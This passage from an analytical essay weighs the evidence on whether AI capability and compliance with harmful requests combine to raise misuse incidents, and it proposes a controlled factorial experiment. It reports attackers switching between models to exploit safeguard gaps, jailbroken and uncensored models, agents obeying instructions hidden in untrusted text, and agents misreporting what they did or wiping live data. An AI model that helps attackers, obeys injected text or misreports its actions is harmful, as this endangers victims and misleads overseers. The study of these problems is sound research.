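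Attackers don't always want the most capable model either. *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a WIRED article, reports that the four groups almost always used older versions. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) adds that two of the four ran their models with simple software and still broke into many organizations. Price probably also matters. Forlini reports that one attacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude Code to attack more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100, or roughly $50 per breach.

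The four groups also switched between models to exploit differences in their safeguards. This complicates the idea of synergy within one system, because an attacker could use a capable model for steps that look harmless and a compliant one for the rest. No single model would then need both traits. A dataset with one row per version can't represent such an attack well, whichever version the incident is assigned to.

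Evidence about which models criminals use is also selective. CrowdStrike could identify the models because the groups had left their servers open, yet its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) introduces the tools as DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM". Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels used mostly closed models, but the researchers studied logs that hackers had accidentally exposed, including some from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. People who run open models privately may leave fewer such traces. ThreatDown (2026), a security vendor, found that most "criminal AI" is a jailbroken or resold mainstream model, or a scam, so a report that names the product may not identify the underlying model.

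### Other causes that vary with both traits

Safeguards differ between weak and strong models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Criminals used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only case involving the stronger Fable or Mythos models was one of distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that extra safeguards greatly reduce what its strongest models will do in cyberattacks. These safeguards may well explain why the stronger models are nearly absent, but price, restricted access or Anthropic's choice of notable cases may also explain it. An analyst who ignored these factors might wrongly conclude that capability makes a model safer.

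Ease of access varies with compliance. Alger (2026) reports that ThreatDown's researchers found 6,644 models with labels such as "uncensored" on the hosting site Hugging Face. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. These models are more compliant than most, but they are also free to download, and nobody can ban a person who runs one at home. Any of these differences could explain a high incident rate among them.

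Popularity affects the rate even after the analyst divides by sessions. If two identical models attract the same number of criminals, but one also has ten times as many office workers, its incident rate will be about a tenth of the other's.

Misuse can also change the traits, as when a developer tightens refusals after an attack. David Kenny, a psychologist who writes about interaction models, notes that researchers who don't randomize have to assume the direction of causation, and that reversing that direction can reverse the interaction.

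Finally, a model's own incident rate may be a poor guide to a safeguard's overall effect, because blocked attackers may switch to another model. Suppose one model has 12 incidents per 10 million sessions, and an equally capable model that refuses misuse more often has 4. Making the first model refuse as often as the second would seem to prevent 8 incidents. If half of the attackers behind those 8 incidents then succeeded with another model, it would prevent only 4.

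### Use accidents as a comparison

One check on these explanations is to fit the same statistical model to accidental incidents, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files. Epidemiologists would call accidents a *negative control outcome*, meaning one that the suspected cause (here, willingness to help with harmful requests) should barely affect, but that shares some of the same biases. If capable, compliant models also have unusually many accidents, then press attention, weak monitoring or riskier deployments may be inflating their misuse records too.

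| Invented recorded incidents per 10 million sessions | Baseline | More capability | More propensity | More of both | Multiplicative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Accidents | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

The misuse figures have an additive contrast of 10. But the accident figures suggest that something unrelated to misuse raises recorded incidents by 50% when both traits are high. Dividing the misuse rate for that group, 18, by 1.5 gives a corrected rate of 12, which lowers the contrast to 4 and the multiplicative ratio to 1.

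This correction relies on the strong assumption that the hidden bias affects both kinds of incident equally. Accident victims often know which product they were using, whereas criminals conceal it. The comparison also can't detect the effect of offenders' choice of model, since nobody chooses a model in order to have an accident. Similar results for accidents and misuse would be a good reason to doubt synergy, but different results would rule out only the biases that the two share.

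### What controlled replications found

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing one thing at a time. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a system called ROGUE-AI that turns public reports of AI agent incidents into offline tests. They attempted 108 replications of 96 incidents. All but two had at least one control, usually a matched copy without the hazard blamed in the report.

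In one replication, an agent has to fix a bug, but the project's tests share a database with the live website, so running them wipes real records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Code checks the records afterwards, since agents sometimes misreport what they did.

The researchers ran each condition three times with two GPT models, one Claude model, one Gemini model and one DeepSeek model. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of control runs. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51.

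This is strong evidence that an agent's surroundings greatly affect whether harm occurs. An incident model that includes only capability and propensity could leave out most of the factors that determine it, particularly if developers give their strongest models more tools and permissions.

It is much weaker evidence that the choice of model hardly matters. The share of variance that models explain depends on which models are in the study, and these five were all recent and fairly strong. The five caused no harm in 51 of the replications, but older or weaker models caused harm in 23 of those 51 without any change to the test. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency. The five also differed widely on some tasks. In tests where an agent could follow instructions hidden in untrusted text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash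 in 28%.

ROGUE-AI also provides little evidence about misuse. Of the 72 incidents in its catalogue that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. Its 108 replications include 60 with an attacker, but the attacker usually works against the user, for example through a malicious web page or tool. The paper excludes incidents caused by a malicious owner of the agent, which are closest to misuse, and does not vary compliance with harmful requests separately from capability.

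One of their results weakens the case for using accidents as a comparison. In 63 of 208 harmful runs, removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, cut harm by at least half. A model that goes along with requests too readily may therefore cause more accidents as well as more misuse.

### The claim that capability matters little

CSET's claim that harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities" comes from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). Hoffmann based it on a close reading of more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, not on a calculated correlation, and then checked 200 more incidents chosen at random. AI failures contributed to 89 of the random incidents.

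This supports Hoffmann's modest conclusion that a system's tendency to cause harm isn't always tied to its capabilities. A law that covered only the most powerful models would miss many real harms. But the study gives no capability scores or usage figures, and an incident database leaves out systems without incidents. Suppose 80 of 100 incidents involve single-purpose systems, such as search rankings, and 20 involve general-purpose models. If companies have deployed 10,000 single-purpose systems and 100 general-purpose models, the general-purpose models have 25 times as many incidents per system.

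The evidence on misuse is even weaker. In 48 of the 200 random incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether somebody had misused a model or built a system to cause harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reached a similar conclusion about children, finding that harm occurred alongside deployment failures, governance failures and misuse more often than alongside model defects. It too counts incidents without fitting a model, and it treats findings about types of failure as provisional because its two coders agreed only moderately. Since both studies mix misuse with other harms, neither is much evidence against synergy.

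### A factorial experiment

A *factorial experiment* varies two causes independently and tests every combination. A developer could run one within a single model family, so that training data and design differ as little as possible. A small model and a large one would provide low and high capability. The developer would then train one copy of each to comply with, say, 10% of harmful requests and another to comply with 30%.

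The training has to change one trait without changing the other. Copies of the same size should do equally well on harmless tasks, and copies with the same compliance target should comply equally often whatever their size. If the larger model learns refusal more easily, it needs less refusal training.

Each copy would then help an automated attacker steal fake records from a simulated company network with no internet connection. The attacker would have fixed skills and a fixed time limit, and code would check whether the records had left the network. The attacker should try every task with all four copies, because ROGUE-AI's results suggest that tasks will differ from one another far more than models will.

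Suppose the success rate is 2% for the copy with low capability and low compliance, 4% with only capability raised, 6% with only compliance raised, and 12% with both raised. The additive contrast is 4 percentage points. If runs are independent, detecting it with 80% power takes about 1,080 runs per copy, or 4,300 in all, which is practical for automated tests. Testing only these four combinations is the most efficient design for estimating the interaction. A grid with three levels of each trait is only 44% as efficient, but it also lets researchers check whether the effects curve.

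A positive contrast wouldn't be very surprising, since a model has to comply before its help can succeed. We would learn more from cases where this two-step account fails. For example, a model trained to refuse might give worse help when it does comply, or an attacker with many retries might succeed even with a model that usually refuses. The developer should therefore record compliance and success separately, and vary the attacker's skill and number of retries.

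The simulation's results would apply to only one model family, however many runs it included. It also leaves out police, account bans and defenders who respond to an attack. Most importantly, it measures success per attempt, while an incident rate also depends on how many attempts people make. If attackers make 100 attempts per 10 million sessions on each system, the invented success rates give an additive contrast of 4 incidents per 10 million sessions. If they instead make 300 attempts on the capable, compliant system and 50 on each of the others, the contrast is 32.
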